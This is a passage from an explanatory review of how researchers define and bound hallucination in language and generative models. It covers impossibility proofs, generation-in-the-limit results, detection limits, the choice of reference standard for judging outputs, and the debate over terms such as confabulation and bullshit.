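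Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this limit, restricting their statements to arbitrary facts and saying there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic ones, such as 17 < 124,398. Das and Srivastava suggest a much broader reading, in which Ω could contain every sequence of words short enough for the model to process. The assumption is not credible under that reading, because it would make a paraphrase of a known fact, which would count as new, no more likely to be true than a random string of words.

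A separate problem, as Das and Srivastava point out, is that the framework defines truth only by the support of the document distribution. For a model trained on samples from Wikipedia, any statement in Wikipedia counts as a fact and any other statement counts as a hallucination, whether or not it is true. If the model correctly inferred something nobody had written down, its measured hallucination rate would therefore rise.

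A model can generate new statements without generating false ones if the new statements follow from patterns it has learned. But if they are claims about arbitrary facts absent from its training data, almost all of them will be false. Most real answers contain both kinds of statement. A new biography, for example, may follow every rule of grammar and chronology and still give the wrong birthday.

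### What abstaining changes

A model can avoid the second kind of error by not stating arbitrary facts it hasn't learned. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. The paper gives the example of a system that answers questions using a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This system makes no errors, but it can do very little.

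Abstaining doesn't contradict the lower bound, because it makes the model miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense. The model outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the documents. In the example with a missing mass of 0.20, a model that never hallucinates has a miscalibration of at least 0.18 with 95% probability.

Calibration can mean two things, and this argument applies to only one of them. Kalai and Vempala's kind requires a model to make statements roughly as often as documents make them. The more familiar kind requires a model's confidence in an answer to match its chance of being right. A model that gives each of 365 dates the same probability of being someone's birthday is calibrated in the second sense, and can use those probabilities to recognise that it doesn't know the date. It hallucinates only if it picks one anyway. Further training could therefore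 worsen a model's calibration in the first sense while preserving or improving it in the second.

In practice, developers may fail to preserve both. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning. They present this as consistent with their theory, but the test measured confidence in answers, which is the kind of calibration a model needs to abstain well.

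Abstention also fails when a model is confidently wrong. The safeguard in the SimpleQA experiment still left 9% to 20% of questions with wrong answers. It catches only answers that change, and a model with an overshadowed fact tends to repeat its mistake. Looking facts up can help here, and Das and Srivastava treat a searchable collection as an extension of the corpus. But the combined system can still innovate beyond what it finds, and if a search fails, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing.

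## What do the other impossibility proofs show?

The missing-mass bounds concern arbitrary facts that a finite corpus leaves out. Other researchers have derived impossibility results from the limits of computation, or from the fact that training data contain true statements but few labelled false ones. These results use different definitions of hallucination, and each can be avoided under different conditions.

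### A truth that contradicts every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a program that returns one answer to every question. It represents the truth as a function f that gives the only correct answer to each question. A model counts as hallucinating if its answer differs from f's on at least one question, however much it has been trained.

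Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They list the models down the side of a table and the questions along the top, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. They then define the truth by going down the diagonal and changing each answer.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
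|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** | yes |
| Model 4 | no | no | yes | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes | yes |

Model 4 gets the first three questions right but fails on the fourth, because we chose a true answer there that differs from the model's. The table continues forever in both directions, and every model fails on at least one question. If answers can be any string of text, we can also make the true answer to question n differ from the answers of models 1 to n. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions.

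The list can include every program whose running time is limited by a fixed power of the question's length. According to Xu and colleagues, this covers all existing language models. No procedure can list all programs that always finish, but the argument still applies to any one such program and its training stages.

The truth in this proof is computable, since we can find answer n by running model n on question n and changing the result. So some program answers every question correctly, but it isn't on the list. The theorem shows that no single way of training works for every possible truth. It doesn't show that every model errs on a particular task. A pocket calculator, for example, can add without error.

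Xu and colleagues conclude that real models must hallucinate because the formal world of their proof is part of the real one. This step is weak, because we have no reason to think that people ask the questions on which the constructed truth contradicts the model. The paper also names specific tasks that are too hard for models, such as listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are about 10¹⁵ strings. A model that can't finish the list has reached a real limit, but running out of time is not much like inventing a reference. Xu and colleagues concede that their result doesn't cover errors on problems that a model has enough computational power to solve, and recalling a chemist's birthday takes far less than a model has.

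They describe two ways a model could avoid hallucinating. A model that never answers questions outside its training data never hallucinates, although a strict reading of their definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch too. A model can also use an outside source, such as a database, for information about the truth that its training examples don't contain. This works only if the source has the right answers. If the source is just another program, it and the model together form a larger program, and the diagonal argument applies to that program.

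### Infinitely many errors can be rare

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument. They show that, even if each question has several acceptable answers, there is some truth for which every computable model is wrong on infinitely many questions. But they point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 0 with probability 1/2, question 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. If a model is right on questions 0 to 19 and wrong on all the others, a user gets a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

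They prove that, whatever the truth is, a learner can make the probability of hallucination as small as we like if it has enough training examples with acceptable answers. The proof uses a program that memorises the examples and returns an empty string for any other question. This works because unseen questions rarely come up when there is enough data.

Enough data can be an absurd amount. With an alphabet of 27 symbols, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible questions of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no method can manage with much less data in the worst case, because without assumptions about the truth, the answer to one question gives no information about the answer to another. To know in advance how much data is enough, the developer also needs some limit on how often long questions occur.

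The reply shows that the diagonal argument gives no reason to expect frequent hallucinations, though it doesn't show that they are easy to remove. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, infers from the theorem of Xu and colleagues that developers should manage hallucination instead of trying to eliminate it. The theorem doesn't support this advice, though the advice may be good. Suzuki and colleagues attribute any practical problem to the data or the algorithm.

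### Learning from true examples alone

Real learners do better than memorisers when the truth follows a pattern. *No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2024) examines how much a learner must assume about that pattern. In the paper, T is the set of true statements, and the hallucination rate is again the probability that the model generates something false.

The learner sees examples from a source that never produces a falsehood. A proper learner has to choose its model from a fixed collection, such as all the distributions one network architecture can represent, while an improper learner may output any distribution.

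Wu and colleagues prove that proper learning can fail even when the collection contains only two models and one of them is flawless. Suppose statements are points on a line from 0 to 1. One model generates random points from the left half, and the other from the right half. Every point in one half is true, but in the other half only a large, finite number of scattered points are true. The source takes its examples equally from both halves.

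The learner sees scattered points on both sides. If no example repeats, it cannot tell from the data which half is full and which is sparse. With 1,000 examples, several million scattered true points are enough to make a repeat unlikely. A learner that picks the sparse half has a hallucination rate of 100%, because a random point there is almost never a true one. For any learning method, some arrangement of the true points leads the learner to pick the sparse half more than a third of the time.

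An improper learner can avoid errors by repeating its training examples, but then it produces nothing new. To do better, it needs a restriction on what the truth could be. Wu and colleagues require T to belong to a known class of sets with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of statements that the class can divide into true and false in every possible way.

For example, suppose a learner knows that the valid eight-bit strings are either all those with an even number of 1s or all those with an odd number. The VC dimension is 1, and a single example is enough to tell which. If any set of strings could be the valid one, the VC dimension is 256. For the birthdays of 1,000 people, the VC dimension is 1,000, because each person's date can be right or wrong regardless of the others.

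With d as the VC dimension, ε as the permitted hallucination rate and δ as the permitted chance of failure, the number of examples needed is at most about

(d · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

up to a constant factor. The learner keeps every possible truth that fits the examples. It then considers only distributions that would have a low hallucination rate under all of these truths, and chooses the most informative one. Information can mean, for instance, the probability of producing something outside the training data. With high probability, the true source is among the distributions considered, so the learner's choice is at least as informative as the source.

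For some classes, any learner this informative needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε. This fits the earlier contrast between patterns and arbitrary facts, since d is 1 for the parity rule but grows with each birthday added.

The same restriction isn't enough for a proper learner. Suppose the truth is one of two sets of 100 statements that share a single statement, and the source only produces the shared one. An improper learner can safely repeat that statement. A proper learner that has to spread its output evenly over one of the two sets may choose the wrong set, and 99% of its output is then false. Wu and colleagues rule out such cases by also requiring the source's examples to narrow down the possible truths until one available model has a low hallucination rate under all that remain.

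A large network has far more than two distributions to choose from, so we can't estimate its error rate from these examples. They do show that truthful data can't guarantee truthful output without an assumption about the facts themselves.

### Valid output without knowing the rule

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reaches a more hopeful result. It defines a language as any infinite set of strings and gives the learner a numbered list of possible languages. An adversary secretly picks one, K, and reveals its strings one at a time in any order, eventually including every string. After each example, the learner outputs a string it hasn't yet seen, and nobody tells it whether the output was right. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs belong to K.

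In one small family of languages, the strings are integers. The possible languages are the set of all integers and, for each j = 0, 1, 2, …, the set of all integers from −j upwards.

No learner can reliably identify the right language. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "from 0 upwards". It then shows −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "from −1 upwards", then shows −2, and so on. If the learner stops changing its guess, the adversary keeps going upwards and the guess stays wrong. If the learner changes its guess forever, the adversary eventually shows every integer, so the right answer was "all integers" and the learner was wrong infinitely often. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identification is impossible for many simple families of languages, and Dana Angluin later characterised the few for which it is possible.

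But generating valid integers is easy. The learner adds 1 to the largest number it has seen, and the result belongs to every language that fits the examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm succeeds for every countable collection, meaning one that we can arrange in a numbered list.

Their algorithm looks for critical languages, which are those that fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. At step t, the learner takes the last critical language among the first t and outputs a new string from it. Using the first language on the list that fits can fail. If "all integers" comes first, no example ever contradicts it, so the learner may keep producing numbers that are too low.

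This works because each language listed before K that doesn't contain all of K eventually conflicts with an example. Once they all have, K stays critical forever. Any critical language listed after K lies inside K, so its strings are valid. In the integer family, the algorithm settles on the integers from the smallest example upwards, even when the true language is all integers.

The theorem sets no general limit on how long this takes, and the learner gets no signal when it has stopped making errors. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) give a different algorithm for which the number of distinct examples needed depends on K but not on their order. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if it can only check whether a given string belongs to a given language, so theirs uses other operations as well.

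### The price in breadth

Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm may generate from an ever narrower part of K. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) shows that this is often unavoidable. In this paper, a model has breadth if it can produce every string of K that it hasn't seen.

In the integer family, a model with breadth must eventually rule out all numbers below −j if the truth is "from −j upwards", but must allow them if the truth is "all integers". The adversary can use the same strategy as before, each time waiting for the model to rule out the lower numbers and then revealing one of them. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that breadth without hallucination is impossible for every collection in which identification is impossible. They assume that a program can determine whether the model could ever produce a given string, an assumption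 that holds for any model that writes one token at a time. The result also holds when the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an adversary.

Charikar and Pabbaraju tried a weaker requirement. From some point on, if we stopped supplying examples and let the learner run forever, its outputs, together with everything already shown or generated, would have to cover K. They prove that this too is impossible for some collections, including one that contains the set of all integers. A learner that has ruled out all but finitely many of the numbers below −j leaves infinitely many integers uncovered if K is the set of all integers.

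More recent work suggests that avoiding hallucination requires giving up less breadth. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that Kleinberg and Wei have found an algorithm that generates at least half of K, in a limiting sense, for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the learner can't use strings that the adversary has already shown. This result is consistent with the impossibility of breadth because Kleinberg and Wei count everything the learner generates while new examples keep arriving. In the integer family, each lower number that the adversary reveals makes more numbers safe to output.

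Panigrahi and colleagues also allow a learner to make errors forever, as long as they are rare enough. For example, a learner that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps, and its error rate falls towards zero. They show that for some collections, a learner can bring its error rate towards zero but can't stop making errors. For every rate above zero, there is another collection for which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower. In the worst case they found, an adversary can prevent any given learner from ever producing a correct string.

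These collections are all uncountable, meaning too large for a numbered list. The languages that grammars or programs can define form a countable collection, because grammars and programs are finite texts. Suzuki and colleagues argue that we have no guarantee that the truth is even computable, so it may not belong to this countable collection.

### Can a program detect hallucinations without labelled errors?

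Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give a detector true examples from K and let it check, for any string, whether a model can produce it. The detector must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the model can produce anything outside K. They prove that this is possible exactly when identification is possible.

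Suppose a model can output any integer. It hallucinates if only the integers from 0 upwards are valid, but not if all integers are. An adversary shows the detector 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reports hallucination, then reveals −1 and waits for the next report. Repeating this makes the detector wrong infinitely often.

Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a different family, in which each language contains all the multiples of some number. This example is mistaken. Detection is possible for this family, because the smallest positive number in the data eventually identifies the language. The mistake does not affect the theorem.

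If the detector also receives false strings labelled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection. It reports no hallucination until it receives a false string that the model can produce. But it can never confirm that a model doesn't hallucinate, because the next false string might be one the model can produce. The proof also assumes that every false string eventually appears with its label. Karbasi and colleagues see their result as theoretical support for training on human feedback, but real feedback covers only a tiny share of possible errors.

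The theorem concerns everything a model could output. Judging one fixed statement is easy in the same setting, because a detector can call the statement false until it appears among the true examples. A true statement will eventually appear and a false one never will, so the detector's answer is eventually correct in either case. This would be useless in practice because the wait has no limit, but it means the theorem doesn't rule out programs that check individual claims.

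### Do the proofs explain recombination errors?

All these definitions count any output that differs from the truth as a hallucination, whether it is a page of gibberish or a convincing fake reference. Kalavasis and colleagues informally describe a hallucination as plausible but false text of unclear origin, and exclude errors copied from training data, but plausibility isn't part of their formal definition. The proofs therefore can't explain why errors look right. They also don't predict how often real models make them, because the error rates in the proofs come from specially constructed cases.

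The other impossibility proofs help explain why true examples may fail to correct a model that recombines parts too freely. The set L, which contains every output whose parts all pass the check, also contains every valid output, so no true example can contradict a learner that mistakes L for the set of valid outputs. In the parity puzzle, each new string with an even number of 1s is consistent with the hypothesis that all 256 strings are valid.

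In practice, the learner would have indirect evidence. If all strings were equally likely, the chance of drawing 20 even ones in a row would be about one in a million. Such evidence doesn't count in the proofs, because the examples can come in any order or from any distribution over the valid outputs. Real training uses frequencies, so it can do better than the worst case.

The proofs also don't explain why a model would adopt L instead of some other set that is too large. For images, the work on patches suggests an answer, because a network that processes only small parts can't rule out combinations of them. A labelled error can show that a set is too large, which true examples can't do. For example, one string with an odd number of 1s, marked as invalid, refutes the hypothesis that every string is valid, though it doesn't reveal the parity rule.

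## Should an output be checked against the data, the source or the world?

The impossibility proofs all take the set of true outputs as given. In practice, an evaluator has to choose a reference standard, meaning what to compare outputs with. Suppose a user supplies a text that wrongly gives the chemist's birthday as 3 March, and the model correctly answers 9 October. The answer is a hallucination if the reference standard is the supplied text, but not if it is the world.

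### Does the output follow from the source?

The oldest standard for text is the source that the user supplies. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) examines this standard for systems that turn database records into sentences. Suppose a record describes a restaurant as Italian and cheap. Under Dušek and Kasner's 2020 definition, the system hallucinates if its sentence doesn't follow from the record, and it omits something if the record doesn't follow from its sentence. Ji and colleagues' division into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination ignores omissions. The table applies both schemes, and van Deemter's own, to four sentences.

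| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | van Deemter |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Italian restaurant | Omission | Not covered | Too weak |
| An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Too strong |
| A vegetarian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Independent |
| An affordable Norwegian restaurant | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | Contradictory |

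Each of the older schemes puts two different errors in the same class. Dušek and Kasner's scheme groups the vegetarian restaurant, which the record neither supports nor contradicts, with the Norwegian one, which it contradicts. Ji and colleagues' scheme groups outputs that only add a detail with outputs that add a detail and omit everything else. Van Deemter's scheme classifies an output by whether it follows from the input, whether the input follows from it and, if neither does, whether the two contradict each other.

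Van Deemter acknowledges that this scheme has gaps too. It puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same class as the vegetarian restaurant, because both are logically independent of the record. A literal-minded checker might reject "wall-to-wall sunshine" because the weather data mention no walls. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter's group departed from testing whether the output follows from the input, and told annotators to overlook claims about a restaurant's "amazing atmosphere" because a dissatisfied customer could hardly prove them false in court.

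Open-ended requests are a bigger problem. If a user asks a chatbot for an essay, the input doesn't contain what the essay should say. We could treat all the training data as the input, but the data contain contradictions, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so no output would be a hallucination. To avoid this, we would need a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

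An output can also mislead without adding anything. In an example that van Deemter takes from work on the logic of lying, a speaker boasts of having a permanent job but doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt. The statement is true, but the listener will probably infer something false.

A source can also be a picture, as in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images. Its annotation rules count "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the photograph shows a generic tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Annotators therefore need some knowledge of the world even to decide what the source supports.

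### Would the true process have produced it?

Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, compare outputs with the process that produced the data. They study prompts that contain a few solved examples followed by a new question, x. They assume that a hidden mechanism f generated the examples, such as a rule for labelling news stories, possibly with some randomness. A set A of answers is (1 − ε)-likely if

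P(y ∈ A | f, x) ≥ 1 − ε

and any answer outside A is a hallucination. Many sets meet this condition, so Jesson and colleagues choose one that leaves out the least probable answers.

For example, suppose a prompt contains two readings from a thermometer and asks for a third. The errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. The true temperature is 20°C, so with ε = 0.05 the likely set runs from 18.04 to 21.96. If the two readings average 21 and the model has no other information about the temperature, its best prediction is a bell curve centred on 21 with variance 1.5. The true hallucination rate is the share of that curve outside the likely set, which is about 22%.

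We can calculate that rate only if we know the true temperature. Jesson and colleagues therefore average the rate over all possible mechanisms, weighting each by its probability given the examples, and call the result the posterior hallucination rate. With n readings, the gap between a predicted reading and a temperature drawn according to those probabilities has variance 1 + 2/n, which gives the following rates.

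| Readings in the prompt | Posterior hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 100 | 5% |

In this example the rate can't fall below 5%, because even a model that used the exact temperature would produce a reading outside the likely set one time in twenty. Such readings are unusual, but they aren't errors.

The likely set does solve one problem with fixed probability thresholds, such as the density threshold Aithal and colleagues use for images or the similar one Yang and colleagues propose for foundation models in general. A fixed threshold can reject every possible sequence of 100 coin tosses, because each one is so improbable. The likely set's cut-off is instead a percentile of the mechanism's own outputs, so none of these equally probable sequences counts as a hallucination.

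Jesson and colleagues estimate the posterior rate for a language model by having it extend the prompt with its own questions and answers, which stand in for further evidence. They then generate an answer from the original prompt and check whether it is among the least probable answers given the extended prompt. In artificial tasks where they could calculate the true rate, the estimates followed it closely but tended to be too low, especially with many examples in the prompt.

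They also tested Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, with ε = 0.75, so any answer that was not very probable counted as a hallucination. The estimates matched the actual error rate for judging sentiment, subjectivity and news topics, but not for a set of medical questions and two tests of textual inference, where the model did little better than guessing. This is a serious limitation because the method has no answer key. If a model gives a wrong answer high probability, the examples it generates are likely to agree with that answer.

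Checking an output against the mechanism also differs from checking it against the world. In one example, six of the model's 24 labels for a story about British canoeists were wrong. Three of the six were "Olympics", which may well describe the story but is not one of the four permitted labels.

### Do the training data support it?

A third standard is the training data. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that the model's training data do not support. This applies whether or not the claim is true, so a false claim that the data support is not a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's standard is looser because it accepts any statement that the process behind the documents could produce, even if that statement is not in the corpus.

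Ramesh and colleagues chose this definition because they were studying what models learn. Differentially private training limits the influence of each example and adds noise, so that an outsider can't tell whether a particular record was in the data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles it had not seen, then asked it to write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, an automatic checker accepted an average of 37.7% of claims after ordinary training and 31.6% after training with the stricter of two privacy settings.

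For 30 of the articles, human annotators rated truth and support separately, using the looser privacy setting. Among the articles that had scored well on the automatic check, privacy lowered the average rating for truth from 0.51 to 0.43 and for support from 0.54 to 0.32. Among those that had scored badly, the truth rating hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.17, but the support rating fell by about half, from 0.19 to 0.09. The sample is small, but privacy seems to reduce support much more than truth.

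*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls a response a "procedural hallucination" if its statements are all true but lack support in the training data. The paper argues that the model is then right only by coincidence. However, its formula counts a statement as supported only if a single training example supports it. Suppose one document says that Ames was born in 1950 and another says that Brandt was born two years after Ames. A model that concludes that Brandt was born in 1952 has reasoned correctly, but its answer counts as a hallucination because neither document supports it alone.

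This standard is also hard to apply, because outsiders can't check whether the training data support a claim if the developer keeps the data secret. Ramesh and colleagues used GPT-J partly because its training data are public.

### Does it agree with a specified world?

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu and colleagues try to cover the different standards with one definition. Their first example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is then asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher working on summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher working on general questions might accept it as true.

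Their definition requires the evaluator to specify a reference world W, which consists of possible states, possible histories of interaction, and rules about which combinations are allowed. The evaluator also specifies a view V, the part of W that the model can see, and a conflict policy P, which settles disagreements between sources. A truth function T then labels each claim as true, false or unknown. An output is a hallucination if it makes at least one observable claim that T labels false. The Holmes example could be set out like this:

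| | Summarising the passage | Answering about the real world |
|---|---|---|
| Reference world | What the passage states | Real people and addresses |
| View | The passage | The passage |
| Conflict policy | The passage overrides other knowledge | Real-world facts override the passage |
| "Holmes has no real address" | False | True |

The definition covers extrinsic hallucinations only if the evaluator assumes that the source is complete and that anything it leaves out is false. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it a population of two million. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia has no capital, so the invented one is false. The population is merely unknown, so by itself it would be a hallucination only under this assumption. But the evaluator would then also have to treat correct additions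 as false, such as the election year in one of the BBC summaries.

Liu and colleagues also want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in a model's picture of the world, excluding bad plans and guesses that training has rewarded. But their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output, so it cannot distinguish a model that learned a wrong date from one that learned no date and guessed the same wrong one.

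They argue against the view that hallucination is mainly a matter of confidence, because a web agent that doesn't know about a "Submit" button may admit its uncertainty but will still fail at its task. They also answer the objection that different tasks need different remedies, replying that a common definition helps explain why a remedy works for one task and not another. Retrieving documents, for example, helps when the reference world W consists of recorded facts, but does much less when W is the state of a running program. They concede that open-ended questions have no complete reference world. An evaluator might use a dated copy of Wikipedia, but the test would then measure agreement with Wikipedia.

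*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition in a benchmark of small grid worlds, chess positions and sessions on a Linux computer. A program has access to the full state of each world, so it can mark the answers without human judges. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5, since superseded, was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what was in view, 5.9% of questions about earlier observations and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as the result of an action.

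The benchmark can present the same world to a model in different ways. GPT-5.4-mini's error rate was 15.4% when it received a list of objects and 29.0% when it received a map drawn in text characters. Some levels also contain notices that contradict what the model has observed. The benchmark's policy is that observations override notices, but the models tended to rely on the notices.

The benchmark counts every wrong answer as a hallucination. This fits the formal definition but is broader than the usual meaning of the word, since a model that mispredicts the spread of a flood may just have reasoned badly.

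In robotics and video games, "world model" has a different meaning. It is a generative model that predicts what an environment will look like after an action. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, apply "hallucination" to predictions that look plausible but depart from how the environment behaves. *MEND* (2026) formally defines a predicted state as a hallucination if it lies outside the set of states that the true dynamics allow. This set is similar to Jesson and colleagues' likely set.

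Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination: a model may misread the scene, ignore the action, or predict an impossible event, such as a ball jumping back into play after a point in Pong. In one misreading, the model reconstructs an unfamiliar maze with the player and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. This looks like a recombination error, and comparing the reconstruction with the true scene in the simulator can confirm it.

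### Five cases

The table applies the main definitions to the same five outputs. "Yes" means that the output is a hallucination. The chemist's true birthday is 9 October. In the three middle cases, the user supplies a text that describes the chemist's work but doesn't include the birthday. In the third case, the right date is missing from the training data but appears in other documents. In the last case, the supplied text gives the wrong date, 3 March, but the model gives the right one, which it learned in training.

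| Reference standard | Six-fingered hand | Wrong birthday, not in the data | Right birthday, not in the data | Wrong birthday copied from the data | Right birthday that contradicts the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied source (Dušek and Kasner) | Yes, but so is any hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Likely set (Jesson and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends on the task |
| Training data (Ramesh and colleagues) | Yes, if a picture makes a claim | Yes | Yes | No | No |
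| Distribution behind the data (Aithal and colleagues; Kalai and Vempala) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Specified world (Liu and colleagues) | Depends on the rules | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the policy |
| One correct answer (Xu and colleagues) | Not covered | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the answer chosen |

For the birthdays, Rathkopf's standard, the thing under study, gives the same verdicts as a specified world in which real facts prevail.

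The wrong birthday that the model made up is a hallucination under all the definitions. The standards designed for text are harder to apply to the six-fingered hand. A request for "a hand" doesn't imply any particular number of fingers, so on a strict reading every picture adds something that the source doesn't support. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, someone would first have to write a rule about fingers that allows for the few people who have six.

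A correct detail that is missing from the data, such as a person's birthday, matters most when a reader needs to trace every statement. In a summary of a patient's records, an unsupported diagnosis is dangerous even if it turns out to be correct, because the doctor can't see where it came from. In answers to general questions, treating every unsupported statement as an error would penalise a model for correct inferences.

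Checking an output only against the training data misses mistakes the model copied from those data, such as a wrong birthday. A medical myth repeated from the data would count as correct, but a patient who follows the advice may come to harm. However, if a researcher comparing two training methods counts copied mistakes, the results will reflect the quality of the data as well as the quality of the methods.

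Whether a model should correct mistakes in its source depends on what the user wants. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a witness statement needs the witness's mistakes left in, while an editor checking the same statement wants them corrected. Liu and colleagues recommend telling the model which source should prevail. Otherwise, a test may penalise the model for not following a policy that nobody stated.

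These choices also affect whether a remedy seems to work. Suppose that, of 100 answers, 80 are true and supported by the training data, 8 are true but unsupported, 5 are false and copied from the training data, and 7 are false and unsupported. The hallucination rate is 12% against the world and 15% against the training data. If the developer corrects the faulty pages and the model learns the corrections, the rate against the world falls to 7% and the rate against the training data stays at 15%. If the model instead declines to give the 8 true but unsupported answers, the rate against the world stays at 12% and the rate against the training data falls to 7%. Rating truth and support separately, as Ramesh and colleagues' annotators did, would show both changes.

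None of these standards takes account of how a false statement affects the reader. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, point out that a false statement gets the same label whether a reader notices and ignores it or acts on it. They designed a questionnaire about how reliable a model's answers seem and tested it with 193 people. On a scale from −1 to 1, the answers scored 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources that could be checked and 0.09 for presentation that did not mislead. These scores reflect the participants' impressions, as the researchers did not check whether the answers were true.

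### Is "hallucination" the right word?

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, and critics object that a language model doesn't perceive anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Mills and Angell, who call the term an anthropomorphic misnomer. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) adds that the term obscures the mechanism of next-token prediction. The same paper claims that readers apply the label based on whether an output is useful, not whether it is correct. That may describe some everyday use, but none of the definitions in the table depend on usefulness.

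In *“Hallucinating” AIs Sound Creative, but Let’s Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, Bown objects that the word "hallucination" implies that the model portrays facts accurately the rest of the time. Bown gave GPT-4 the words "Development and the", which begin the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing, and asked it to complete the title. The model's answer ended with "Evolution by Any Other Name?", which is the title of a different paper. This is a recombination error, and the model would have used the same steps to produce the right title. Bown suggests that it might be better to call everything the model produces a hallucination. That would bring back Mjolsness's original usage, but we would then need another word for the errors.

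The most common alternative to "hallucination" is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false accounts that the speaker believes. According to *Confabulation* (2024), its advantages are that it doesn't imply perception or an intent to deceive, and that it is more considerate of people with mental illness. But it is still a psychiatric term for something people do, and many researchers use the two words interchangeably.

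Using the word "confabulation" instead does not settle the definition, because it also has more than one meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) keeps "hallucination" as the general term and restricts "confabulation" to errors that persist no matter what the user changes when running the model. If the model has the relevant information but still answers wrongly, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". Müller and colleagues list semantic entropy as a method for detecting confabulations, but it measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when the question is repeated. A model that always gives the same wrong birthday might therefore be confabulating in the first sense but not in the second.

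*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that chatbots produce bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, rather than lies or hallucinations. In a passage quoted in Language Log's post of the same name, Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, because he seems to be trying to tell the truth but doesn't care whether he succeeds. Hicks and colleagues argue that this description fits a program designed to produce convincing text without any concern for truth.

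*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, in Scientific American, adds that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things". The term therefore describes how the text was produced, not whether it is accurate. It applies equally to the right and wrong birthdays in the table, so it can't replace "hallucination" in an error rate. The point about design is weaker for models that developers have trained to answer accurately or to abstain, though such training doesn't show that a program cares about truth.

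"Bullshit" can also be criticised as anthropomorphic, since only someone who could care about the truth can be indifferent to it in Frankfurt's sense. Gunkel and Coghlan made this criticism in 2025, according to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025). They don't object to metaphors as such, but think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" fit better. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues for memorable terms that identify particular problems instead of a blanket moral judgement.

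Liu and colleagues would keep "hallucination" because it is too well established to ban. Müller and colleagues report that the survey in *AI Hallucinations* covered fourteen bibliographic databases and found no consistent usage of the word. But researchers who report a hallucination rate can remove most of the ambiguity by stating what they checked the outputs against, and they would have to do the same if they called it a confabulation rate.

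## What separates a hallucination from a discovery?

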